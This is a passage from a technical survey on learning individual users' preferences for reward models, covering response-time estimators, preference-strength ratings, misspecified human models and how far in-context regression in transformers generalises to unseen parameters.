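With a reward difference of 1, the average of z/t is 3.57 instead of the 2 required by the identity. With a difference of 2 it is 6.72 instead of 4, and with a difference of 6 it is 15.9 instead of 12. The decoder could learn to divide by a constant inflation factor, but the factor falls from 1.79 to 1.33 over this range, so the summary is again a curved function of θ. With K = 1, the one-layer model therefore remains biased even with unlimited demonstrations, although its estimates no longer have a ceiling.

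Averaging the K choices and the K times before dividing reduces the problem. For weak preferences, the ratio is still too large on average, by a fraction of about 2/(3K), which is 7% when K is 10. Sun and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of each ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

This requirement is hard to meet for a single new user. Sixteen demonstrations with K = 10 would take 160 answers from ten people who share the user's θ. Finding the other nine would require already knowing the θ that the model is supposed to infer. The user could instead answer every question ten times. Li and colleagues' estimator uses repeated answers this way, dividing the sum of the choices by the sum of the response times for each question. But a person who remembers their first answer may quickly repeat it, which would make the preference look stronger than it is.

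### Learning from one timed answer per question

Response times do not themselves require repeated questions. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, estimate one person's θ from single answers to different questions. With boundaries at ±½, their method chooses the w that minimises the average of

t(φᵀw)² − zφᵀw.

The solution is θ̂ = (2T)⁻¹μ̂, where T is the average of tφφᵀ and μ̂ is the same summary of the choices that the binary model used. Because T depends on the person's response times, it adapts the conversion from μ̂ to θ̂ to that person. Someone with strong preferences answers quickly, which makes T small and the estimate large, exactly offsetting the flattening of μ̂. The expected squared error in the reward differences falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers.

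A one-layer model with a fixed U cannot compute this, because T must be inverted separately for each person. But the calculation is equivalent to ordinary linear regression with inputs 2√t·φ and outputs z/√t. A deeper transformer that can perform linear regression in context could therefore use response times without repeated questions.

The researchers tested their method on people choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They estimated each participant's preferences from 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times to the choice data improved the predictions. It also changed the estimated preferences, making participants appear more patient.

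A second solution keeps the one-layer model. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) derive a function w(t) for which the average of z·w(t) is exactly the reward difference. For fast answers, w(t) is close to 1/(2t) − 2. An answer at time 0.1 gets a weight of 3.0, compared with 5 under half the simple ratio, and an answer at time 0.25 gets 0.31 instead of 2.

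They designed w(t) to estimate the average preferences of an anonymous crowd in which each person answers one question. But the average is correct for every reward difference, so w(t) also works for one person answering many questions. If z·w(t) replaced z/t in Sun and colleagues' model, the summary would approach Σθ with K = 1, and Σ⁻¹ would still be the right decoder. A new user would then need to answer each question only once.

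The method in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) also avoids repeated questions and extends to nonlinear rewards such as neural networks. It first fits a rough reward function, for example from the choices alone, and estimates how long each decision should take on average. It then fits the final reward function with a loss designed so that small errors in these first estimates have almost no effect on the result. For linear rewards, Sawarni et al. prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the variance of their estimate grows only polynomially. The last two columns of the table above show the same contrast.

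### Cautious people

All these methods depend on how much evidence a person needs before choosing, which the model represents by the distance a from zero to each boundary. More cautious people have a larger a, so they answer more slowly and more consistently. The probability of picking the first answer becomes σ(2aφᵀθ), while E[z]/(2E[t]) becomes φᵀθ/(2a). A cautious person's preferences therefore look stronger when estimated from choices alone, but weaker when estimated from the ratio that includes response times.

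Sun and colleagues fix a at ½ and note that any other value can be absorbed into θ. This preserves the choice probabilities but changes the average time by a factor of 4a², so the unit of time must also be adjusted. The same adjustment works for everyone only if they are all equally cautious, meaning they share the same a. Suppose most people have a = ½, but a new person has a = 1 and a reward difference of 1. They pick the better option 88% of the time, while the time-based estimate implies 62%. The model still predicts which option they are more likely to choose, because all their weights are off by the same factor.

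A person's own answers can correct this. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out, the time-based method estimates θ/a and logistic regression estimates aθ, so together they determine θ and a. The correction requires enough inconsistent choices for logistic regression to work, so it is least reliable for people with very strong preferences.

### Whether the times can be collected

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models do not record them, but argue that recording them would take little extra equipment. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times.

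Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. They ranked each worker's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to assign larger reward differences to the faster ones. Response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. One possible reason is that workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which added time unrelated to the preference.

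The ranking method did work in simulations, where it matched a choice-only model while using 61% to 83% as much data. It uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one person's answers, so it tolerates differences in speed between people. Its failure on MultiPref is therefore probably due more to the recorded times than to the method. The successful tests on choices about money used options a person can take in at a glance, whereas comparing two chatbot answers requires reading both.

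### Other signals of preference strength

The linear summary would work with any signal whose average is proportional to φᵀθ, not only the response-time signal z/t. A person can also state how strong a preference is.

Willingness to pay comes closest to meeting this condition. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being tested, and the payments were hypothetical. However, if stated amounts are proportional to reward differences, one amount per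 question is enough and K is unnecessary.

Whitfill and Slocum also question whether consistent choices measure how much a preference matters. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats these preferences as equally strong, though the second matters far more. Response times may not distinguish them, because both choices can be quick. Choices and response times reveal how easily a person can tell which option they prefer, but not necessarily how much they would lose by getting the other one.

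Ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are more common. Because they have a top category, the average rating flattens out for strong preferences, as the average choice does, but at a higher preference strength. Developers also have to decide how far apart the categories are. Meta's Llama 2 used fixed margins, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the categories equally by default. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from the data how large a reward difference separates one category from the next. Its models predicted the rating to within one category about 85% of the time. All raters share these thresholds, so a new rater who uses "significantly better" more freely than others would appear to have stronger preferences.

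Ratings have helped only modestly so far. Most developers keep only the direction of the preference, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and Meta dropped the margins in Llama 3 because the gains had diminished. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found that using stated strength raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while using agreement between four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. But measuring agreement again requires several people to answer the same question, and how widely a preference is shared is weak evidence of how strongly one newcomer holds it.

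One can also ask which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collected such judgements from the language model GPT-4.1, so they reflect how different the two answers in each pair look to a model. A new user could judge their own preferences in the same way, which would help in comparing the sizes of their reward differences without response times or numerical ratings.

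## When the assumptions about people or features are wrong

Even a model that can recover every θ can infer the wrong preferences for a new person. The guarantees for response times assume that the new person compares the same kinds of options as people in training did, that the features include everything the person cares about, and that the drift-diffusion model describes how the person chooses. If any of these assumptions fails, the error can persist no matter how many demonstrations the person provides, and it can reverse predicted choices as well as distort preference strength.

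### Options that vary differently from those in training

With response times, the one-layer model learns the decoder Σ_train⁻¹, where Σ_train describes how the difference features vary in training. The new person's summary depends instead on the pairs that this person judges. If the features of those pairs vary according to Σ_test, the summary approaches 2Σ_testθ, and the model's output for a query φ approaches

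2θᵀΣ_testΣ_train⁻¹φ.

The correct output is 2θᵀφ, so the model is right for every person and query only if the two matrices cancel. Sun and colleagues ensure this by drawing the difference features from the same distribution during and after training.

Suppose that detail and warmth vary independently with variance 1 in training, so Σ_train is the identity matrix. The new person judges answers from a different chatbot, which differ twice as much in detail, so the variance of detail is 4 and Σ_test = diag(4, 1). This person likes detail but dislikes warmth even more, with θ = (1, −1.5). In the query, one answer has one more unit of both than the other, so φ = (1, 1). The correct output is −1, but the model outputs 5, so it predicts that the person picks that answer 92% of the time when the true rate is 38%.

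The model overestimates the weight on detail by a factor of four, giving θ = (4, −1.5), because the larger differences in detail enter the summary twice, once through φ and once through the stronger preferences they produce. Correlations cause a similar error. If the new chatbot's more detailed answers also tend to be warmer, with a correlation of 0.8 and both variances still at 1, the model estimates θ = (1, 0.8) for someone whose true θ is (1, 0).

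Leaving out response times does not prevent this error. With Gaussian features, the summary of binary choices points along Σ_testθ, so a decoder proportional to Σ_train⁻¹ tilts the estimate in the same way. Logistic regression avoids the tilt because it uses the features of the person's own comparisons and requires no assumption about how they vary.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that a single layer of linear attention, trained on random linear regression tasks, predicts correctly for any weight vector if the prompts are long enough. This also holds when the query comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations.

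However, the layer fails when the demonstrations' inputs change. Multiplying them by c makes the prediction c² times the correct value for any query, while least squares would still give the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the larger transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which began this line of experiments, failed in the same way.

These results suggest having new users judge pairs from the training pool as a precaution, even if the model will later predict their choices between other answers.

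### Training on varied options

A single linear layer cannot take advantage of training on many pools of options. Zhang and colleagues gave each training prompt its own input variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer has only one decoder for all prompts, and the best compromise divides every part of the summary by 3. If a feature has variance λ in a new prompt, the layer infers λ/3 times the true weight. This is correct only when λ is 3, and on average the layer infers a third of the true weight.

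Zhang and colleagues got better results from larger transformers, which used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on tasks with 20 features. Models trained with fixed input variances handled moderate variation but failed when the test variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, although the models still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. Errors also rose sharply when a prompt contained more examples than the training prompts had. The researchers suspect that the position encodings are responsible, because training doesn't update the encodings for positions beyond the length of the training prompts. In a reward model with this design, adding demonstrations beyond that length could therefore make predictions worse.

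Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, show that depth alone does not solve the problem. They analyse linear attention with L identical layers, trained on inputs with a fixed covariance. With long prompts, their model estimates the weights as

θ − (I − Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test)ᴸθ.

Adding layers reduces the error when the variance changes slightly but increases it when the change is large. In the example above, the true weight on detail is 1, but the estimate is 4 with one layer, −8 with two and 28 with three. If the variance of detail had risen only to 1.5, each additional layer would have halved the error.

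Depth is more useful when the training prompts differ in covariance. If each prompt's covariance is randomly rotated, no fixed decoder suits them all, and Bordelon and colleagues show that the model instead learns ordinary gradient descent on the prompt's own examples. More layers then reduce the error even with unlimited examples, and depth also helped softmax transformers in their experiments. But the step size is fixed after training, so the steps would overshoot on a pool with much larger variances than any in training.

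*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in nonlinear regression with ten inputs, transformers can do well on familiar inputs and still fail in settings where classical estimators generalise exactly. It attributes the failure to the architecture rather than to statistical difficulty. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes adjusting the temperature, a number that controls how sharply attention concentrates on particular examples. In the one-layer linear model, adjusting this single number could correct the length of an estimate but not its direction.

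Another option is to detect unreliable predictions. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives each prediction an interval that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. The intervals remained reliable when the input range and the scale of the weights differed from training. They can show that a prediction is uncertain, but they do not improve it.

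### Preferences the features leave out

Suppose a person cares about accuracy, with weight w, but no feature measures it. If ψ is the difference in accuracy between two answers, the true reward difference is φᵀθ + wψ. With response times and matching covariances, the model's estimate approaches

θ + wΣ⁻¹E[φψ].

Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if accuracy is uncorrelated with all the measured features.

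If someone cares only about accuracy, with w = 2, and accuracy and detail both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the model infers a weight of 1 on detail. This improves its predictions on typical pairs, where the more detailed answer is usually more accurate. But if one answer has two more units of detail and one less unit of accuracy than the other, the model predicts that the person will pick it 88% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. Training a chatbot on the inferred reward would encourage such answers, because adding detail raises the score whether or not it makes the answer more accurate.

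Omitting an uncorrelated feature can also bias the inferred weights when the model is given only choices. Suppose detail and accuracy are independent, each differs by +1 or −1 between the two answers, and the person's weights on them are 1 and 3. Across all pairs, this person picks the more detailed answer only 55% of the time, so logistic regression on detail alone infers a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. When two answers are equally accurate, the person picks the more detailed one 73% of the time. Response times avoid this error if enough people of the same type answer each question, because the effects of accuracy then cancel out in the average.

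A feature's importance can also depend on the situation. If someone gives detail a weight of 2 in medical questions and 0 in small talk, an even mix of demonstrations yields a weight of 1, which is wrong for both. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should keep away from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one. The robot's distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot, even though the person cares about safety equally in both cases.

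Their method learns calibrated features, which adjust each original feature to the situation. People compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. They can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the model when a feature does not matter. A reward model then learns how the person weighs the calibrated features against each other.

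In simulated robot tasks, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, not counting the queries used to learn the features. With 5 to 10 preference queries, it was up to 15% better. The advantage narrowed when all three features depended on context. The method also sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant in certain situations, such as when the stove was off, because randomly chosen pairs covered those situations poorly.

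Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach their own preferences about a robot carrying a utensil. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original features. Six participants agreed on a general pattern for how the utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. A model that learns one set of context effects from its training population could therefore still be wrong about a new person.

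The linear reward model can represent such differences if it has separate features for detail in medical questions and detail in small talk. This adds weights to infer for each person, so each person must provide more demonstrations. Neither this approach nor calibrated features can help with a quality that the original data do not measure.

### People who choose differently from the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far an inferred reward can be from the truth when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. They study rewards inferred from a person's actions by maximum likelihood, which selects the θ that makes those actions most probable under the assumed model. They quantify the model's error with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

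Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, any assumed model and any dataset are compatible with a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose θ is far from the estimate. It states that the squared error for such a person is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible parameters. That constant is too high, since an estimate in the middle of the range from 0 to 1 has a squared error of at most 0.25, but a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance is always possible. If the range of parameters is unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

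The proof constructs a person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the dataset, but only if their θ has a particular value. The overall divergence stays small because the affected actions occupy tiny intervals. This trick does not work for a choice between two answers, because a small divergence on a given pair means the person's probability of picking each answer is close to the model's prediction.

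The paper's second theorem gives a linear bound under strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards in θ by at least a fixed amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. The condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises and then more attractive again, which can happen in simple problems such as the paper's three-by-three grid example.

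With unlimited data, only the assumed model must have this curvature, on average over the questions. No θ can make the assumed model fit the person's choices better than their true choice probabilities do. The true θ therefore fits worse than the estimate by at most the divergence, and the curvature ensures that two values of θ with such a small gap in fit are also close together. Logistic regression has this guarantee if the comparisons cover every feature and the length of θ is bounded.

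The bound is much weaker for strong preferences. With a single feature equal to +1 or −1, the squared error is at most about 10 times the divergence if the weight is between −1 and 1, but the limit rises to about 800 times if the weight can be anywhere between −6 and 6. If people answer 2% of questions at random, logistic regression estimates a weight of 0.98 for someone whose true weight is 1, but only 4.4 for someone whose true weight is 6. The estimate can't exceed 4.6, however strong the preference.

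The experimental results were better than the worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan simulated people who undervalued the future or misunderstood how their actions affected the world, and found that small errors in the behaviour model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward estimate improved as the assumed model got closer to this policy. They pooled the players' data and inferred only the position of the landing pad, so the test provides little evidence about a person who errs differently from everyone else.

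A transformer trained on real choices can learn a bias that most people share, even if no one specifies that bias in advance. Learning it improves the model's predictions but does not separate what people value from the mistakes they make. As a result, someone without the bias may appear to have unusual values.

### How consistently people choose

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler error, misjudging how consistently a person follows their preferences. It represents consistency by a rationality level β, which multiplies the reward difference in the choice model. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better option.

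To estimate β, the researchers asked people to follow known reward functions and observed how often they made mistakes. In simulations, they used four such functions with five responses each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When people were very inconsistent, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and almost as well as using the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high β makes every choice count as strong evidence, so one mistaken choice can nearly rule out the true reward. The same can happen with in-context adaptation. If everyone in training has θ = 6 or θ = −6, an ideal predictor assigns 99.8% probability to one type after a single choice. Someone with θ = 0.5 goes against their preference 38% of the time, so after their first choice the predictor will often favor the type with the opposite preference this strongly.

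Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness and excessive attention to extreme moments. It did not help with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and it often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations given through a deliberately difficult interface, but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

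In comparisons, β and the length of θ have the same effect on choices, so someone who answers carelessly appears to have weaker preferences. Asking people to apply a known criterion, such as picking the more detailed answer, could show how careless they are, provided they are equally careless when expressing their own preferences.

### Response times that reflect something else

A measured response time includes the time needed to read the answers. If reading adds t₀ to every response, the ratio that should equal the reward difference becomes

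E[z] / (2(E[t] + t₀)).

This ratio cannot exceed 1/(2t₀), so reading time reintroduces the upper limit that response times were supposed to remove. The table shows the effect when a tie takes five seconds to decide. Each column is rescaled so that a reward difference of 1 is estimated correctly. A trained decoder could learn this rescaling.

| True reward difference | Estimate with no reading time | With 5 seconds of reading | With 30 seconds of reading | From choices alone |
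|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.35 | 2.05 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.11 | 2.35 | 2.15 |

When response times include 30 seconds of reading, using them is hardly better than using the choices alone. This may be one reason response times did not help on MultiPref, where workers compared chatbot answers. If the reading time were known, subtracting it would solve the problem, but it varies with the person and the length of the answers. Without a correction, preferences between long answers look weaker than equally strong preferences between short ones.

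Caution causes a different error when it varies between questions. If someone requires twice as much evidence before answering medical questions, their preferences on those questions look half as strong in the time-based estimate and twice as strong in their choices. If some features matter mainly in medical questions, the model will misjudge those features relative to the others and may predict the wrong choice.

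Interruptions can have a large effect because the method averages response times. If nine people each answer a question in five seconds and another is interrupted and takes five minutes, the average rises to 34.5 seconds, and the preference looks about one-seventh as strong. Using the median would reduce this effect, but the identity that makes the summary linear holds for averages, not medians.

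Fatigue can push the estimate in either direction. A tired person who rushes and requires half as much evidence shows the reverse pattern, and the disagreement between the two estimates can reveal the rushing. But a tired person may instead pay less attention to the differences between answers, so evidence accumulates more slowly. Their answers then become slower and less consistent, exactly as they would if the person cared less.

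## Evidence from in-context regression on unseen parameters

A trained transformer may fail to infer a θ unlike those in its training data, even when every assumption about the person and the features holds. Most of the evidence on this comes from linear regression, where each demonstration pairs an input x with an output y = wᵀx, sometimes with noise added. The hidden weight vector w corresponds to θ, and x to the difference feature φ.

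Regression isolates the effect of unfamiliar parameters. The output keeps growing as w gets longer, whereas choice probabilities level off. Without noise, w can be solved for exactly from as many linearly independent examples as there are features, so any remaining error comes from the model and not from a lack of information. Experimenters can also choose w precisely, for example by testing a model on weight vectors exactly 30° away from the training ones, or twice as long. They usually keep the input distribution fixed, which excludes the input shift that Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse for softmax attention in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*.

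### Training on two groups and testing between them

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* when a single layer of linear attention can generalize to weight vectors that never occur in training. In their main setting, half of the training vectors come from one subspace of dimension r and half from another at right angles to it. With r = 5, this is like a population in which half the people care only about features 1 to 5 and the other half only about features 6 to 10. The test vectors lie at some angle between the two subspaces. At 45°, they put equal weight on both sets of features, a mixture that has zero probability in training.

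As the prompt gets longer, the trained layer's prediction for a query x_q approaches x_qᵀPw, where P projects w onto the span of the training vectors and so removes any component orthogonal to that span. A mixture of the two groups lies in the span, so the layer recovers it in full.

The theorem also gives a sufficient prompt length. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and δ the squared error one is willing to accept on top of it. If the training prompts contain n examples and the test prompts at least as many, the error stays below δ at every angle when

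n > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1).

For r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 11 × 9, so the prompts need more than 99 examples. The average squared output is 5, so an error of 0.5 is a tenth of the error from always predicting zero. With four groups instead of two, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4 and the prompts need more than 189 examples.

These prompts are long for such an easy problem. Kwon and colleagues' experiments use 20 features, so least squares would recover w exactly from 20 noise-free examples. The layer needs more because it takes only one step of gradient descent. If each prompt had 16 examples in both training and testing, the layer's error would be about 2, or 41% of the average squared output. But this error is the same at every angle, so the layer's predictions are no less accurate for a person with mixed tastes than for someone from either training group.

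If all the training vectors come from a single subspace, the error depends on the angle between that subspace and the test vectors. With unlimited examples, the error is r·sin²(angle) plus the noise. For r = 5, this is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, before noise. At 90° the projection removes all of w, so the layer predicts zero for every query, no matter how many examples it receives.

The theory has an important limitation as a guide to real models, because the best weights for the linear layer depend only on the covariance of the training vectors. Training on two separate groups therefore gives the same weights as training on a single population that fills the space between them, so the layer could not have specialised in the two groups even if that would have lowered its training loss. A deeper transformer could have, so Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture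 on prompts of 150 examples. After training on both subspaces, its error fell nearly to zero at every angle, given enough examples. After training on one subspace, its error matched the formula for the linear layer.

The same pattern appeared with curves. In one experiment, the inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the outputs came from one of three cosine waves of different frequencies, scaled up or down. A transformer trained on only one frequency did worse as the test curves included more of the other two. A transformer trained on all three, but only one at a time, had negligible error on every mixture. The result also held with Hermite polynomials in place of cosines.

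### Rare preferences near the edge of the span

In practice, few directions are completely absent from a population. If a handful of raters care slightly about warmth, warmth is technically in the span. The optimal weights of the linear layer show how much this helps. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the average squared output is V, and the training weights on one feature have mean 0 and variance s. With unlimited examples from a new person, the layer multiplies that person's weight on the feature by

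ns / ((n + 1)s + V),

where n is still the number of examples in each training prompt.

When V = 1 and s = 0.01, warmth accounts for 1% of the variation in outputs. A layer trained on prompts of 16 examples then recovers only 14% of a new person's weight on warmth. Training on prompts of 100 examples raises this to 50%. More examples from the new person do not help, because training has already fixed the multiplier. The multiplier shrinks any apparent interest in warmth because, in the training population, it is probably noise, so the layer underestimates the weight for someone who loves warmth.

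The multiplier is larger when training prompts are longer or when more of the training population cares about the feature. Variety can also speed up training. In their paper on task diversity, Kwon and colleagues report that training is faster on a mixture of overlapping subspaces than on a single distribution with the same span. The layer spends most of the training time learning the directions that the subspaces share, then quickly learns the ones that differ.

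### How wide the training population has to be

Deeper transformers can fail even when the training vectors span the whole space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer transformers on regression with ten features. All the training vectors had length 1 and came from a spherical cap, which contains every direction within a chosen angle of a central one. A 15° cap represents a population with nearly identical tastes, a 90° cap covers half of all directions, and a 180° cap covers them all. The researchers increased the angle in steps of 15° and trained one model for each cap, using prompts of 50 examples. They tested each model on directions ranging from the centre of the cap to almost directly opposite it.

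Models trained on caps below about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. For caps of about 120° or more, the error was low in every direction, including those absent from training. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°. Using two or three layers instead of ten did not move the threshold, nor did changing the number of features.

The span condition cannot explain these failures, because even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent directions. The deeper models also did not learn the symmetry that lets Sun and colleagues' one-layer model handle reversed tastes, and those trained on narrow caps failed on the reversed directions. Their extra flexibility had allowed them to build the population's typical tastes into their predictions.

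With ten features, most directions are close to perpendicular to any given one, so a 120° cap contains 94% of all directions and a 135° cap contains 99.3%. The models that succeeded had therefore generalized only to the small share of directions missing from their training. With three features, a 120° cap contains only 75% of all directions, yet the change still occurred near 120°, so the threshold does not correspond to a fixed share of directions.

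Goddard and colleagues also report that a model trained on the narrow 45° cap first learned to use only the part of each input that lies along the cap's central direction, and took the other directions into account later. A reward model that stopped at the first stage would infer how strongly someone shares the majority's taste but ignore how they differ from it.

### Why an ideal Bayesian cannot leave its prior

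Learning the training population perfectly would make a model worse at predicting for unfamiliar people. The best possible predictor for a known population follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each weight vector by the probability of the observed examples under that vector, so a vector with zero prior probability stays at zero regardless of the evidence. With noisy outputs and enough examples, this predictor converges to the vector in the training population closest to the true one.

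The table shows the resulting error for a true direction 175° from the centre of the cap, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Training cap | Share of directions covered, with ten features | Error of the closest vector in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6% | 2.85 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 |

For the two narrower caps, the ideal Bayesian predictor would have lower error if it ignored the examples and predicted zero. Its error comes entirely from the prior, so adding examples does not reduce it.

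Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, state the same limit for language models that infer a task from a prompt. They suggest getting around it by breaking an unfamiliar task into steps that are each familiar from training, although the errors of the steps then add up. A linear reward also breaks into parts, since the reward difference for someone at (1, 1) is the sum of the differences for people at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the choices of the person at (1, 1) reflect only the sum, so a model cannot use them to infer each part separately as if it came from a familiar person.

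Goddard and colleagues' transformers did better than the ideal Bayesian on unfamiliar directions. They were already somewhat better with caps of only 45°, and with caps of 120° or more, their error was close to zero even on nearly opposite directions. The transformers could do this only because they had not learned the Bayesian solution for their training population.

Comparing the models with least squares suggests that those trained on narrow caps learned a procedure specialised to their population, while those trained on wide caps learned a more general one. Inside their own caps, the narrow-cap models beat least squares when the prompt was short, because they could fill in missing information from the population. The wide-cap models performed about as well as least squares, which makes no assumptions about which directions are likely and so works equally well for all of them. A plausible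 explanation for the threshold is that on a wide cap, information about the population reduces the error so little that training barely favours a specialised procedure over a general one.

### Many people or varied people

Researchers have often measured training diversity by the number of distinct training tasks. Goddard and colleagues varied both this number and the width of the cap. They trained four sets of 120 models, with caps from 15° to 180° and between 4 and 2,048 distinct weight vectors.

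The results fall into three regions. With few weight vectors, models memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. With many vectors from a narrow cap, models handled new vectors inside the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on many vectors from a wide cap succeeded everywhere. The boundary of this last region is diagonal, so a wider cap partly makes up for fewer vectors, and vice versa. When there are few vectors, widening the cap can worsen performance inside the cap because it spreads them too thinly.

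The middle region is the most misleading when evaluating a reward model, because the model would score well there on new people from the training population.

The researchers also tested vectors that lie between training vectors, which correspond to the person at (1, 0) who falls between two clusters. They moved the true vector along the arc from one training vector to another. Models trained on few vectors did about as well as a rule that picks the training vector that best fits the examples. Models trained on many vectors did better than that rule, so they were estimating the new vector rather than just choosing one of the training vectors.

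### Weaker and stronger preferences

Goddard and colleagues trained their models only on weight vectors of length 1, but also tested them on shorter and longer vectors, which correspond to weaker and stronger preferences. They found that models trained on caps of at least about 45° generalised perfectly to the shorter vectors, but they report no such success for the longer ones.

A single linear layer would not have this difficulty in regression. Doubling w doubles every noise-free output in the prompt, which doubles the layer's prediction, so its relative error stays the same. This is not guaranteed for the deeper transformers, and they may adapt less well to someone with stronger preferences than anyone in training than to someone with weaker ones.

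Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, explain that this kind of extrapolation needs an additional assumption because infinitely many rules fit the training tasks equally well but give different predictions beyond them. In their example, a model trained on cannon shots with launch velocities between 30 and 60 predicts too short a flight at 65, because its predictions level off at the edge of the training range.

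The method learns how tasks change into one another. It starts from a familiar task, such as a shot at 60, and applies a change that also occurs between training tasks, such as an increase of 5. Only the combination is new. In experiments, this extrapolated much better than existing methods. For preferences, it would mean learning how people's choices change as their tastes get stronger, and assuming the same pattern continues beyond the strongest tastes in training. The Bradley–Terry model already specifies that pattern, and logistic regression uses it.

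### When the new task follows a different kind of rule

Other experiments seem to show that transformers cannot learn new tasks in context at all. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the two kinds of function it had not seen. Given enough examples in the prompt, each transformer performed about as well as the best fit to those examples by a function of the kind it was trained on. For example, the transformer trained on linear functions treated a quadratic function as if it were linear. A transformer trained on all three kinds did about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best of the three trained on a single kind.

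Wang and colleagues found similar limits in language models. In one test, a random linear rule applied to the model's word embeddings assigned each word to one of ten classes. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored close to 10%, which is chance. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and repeat its label. A small transformer trained on the classification task could solve it, so they attribute Llama's failure to the task's unfamiliarity rather than its difficulty.

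In another test, the examples gave the correct answer spelled backwards, such as "evitisop" for "positive". Llama-3-8B reversed the query word more often than it found the correct answer and reversed that. The model is small and dates from 2024, so neither result is good evidence about the language models of late 2026.

The disagreement with the regression results is mostly about what counts as new. Goddard and colleagues changed the weights in a linear rule, while Wang and colleagues changed the rule itself and state that they do not deny that transformers can handle new instances of a familiar kind. A new θ is a new instance of a linear reward. Someone who likes detail up to a point and then finds it tedious has a nonlinear reward, so Wang and colleagues' results are the relevant ones. A model trained only on people with linear rewards would probably infer the straight line that best fits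 that person's choices.

However, neither position fully covers the other's cases. The models trained on narrow caps failed on new instances of a familiar kind of rule, so knowing that everyone has a linear reward does not guarantee success. The models in the cosine experiment succeeded on curves of a shape that never occurred in training, because those curves were sums of familiar ones. Success there depends on whether the new rule lies in the span of the old ones, in a space of functions instead of weights.

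### Stored tasks and general procedures

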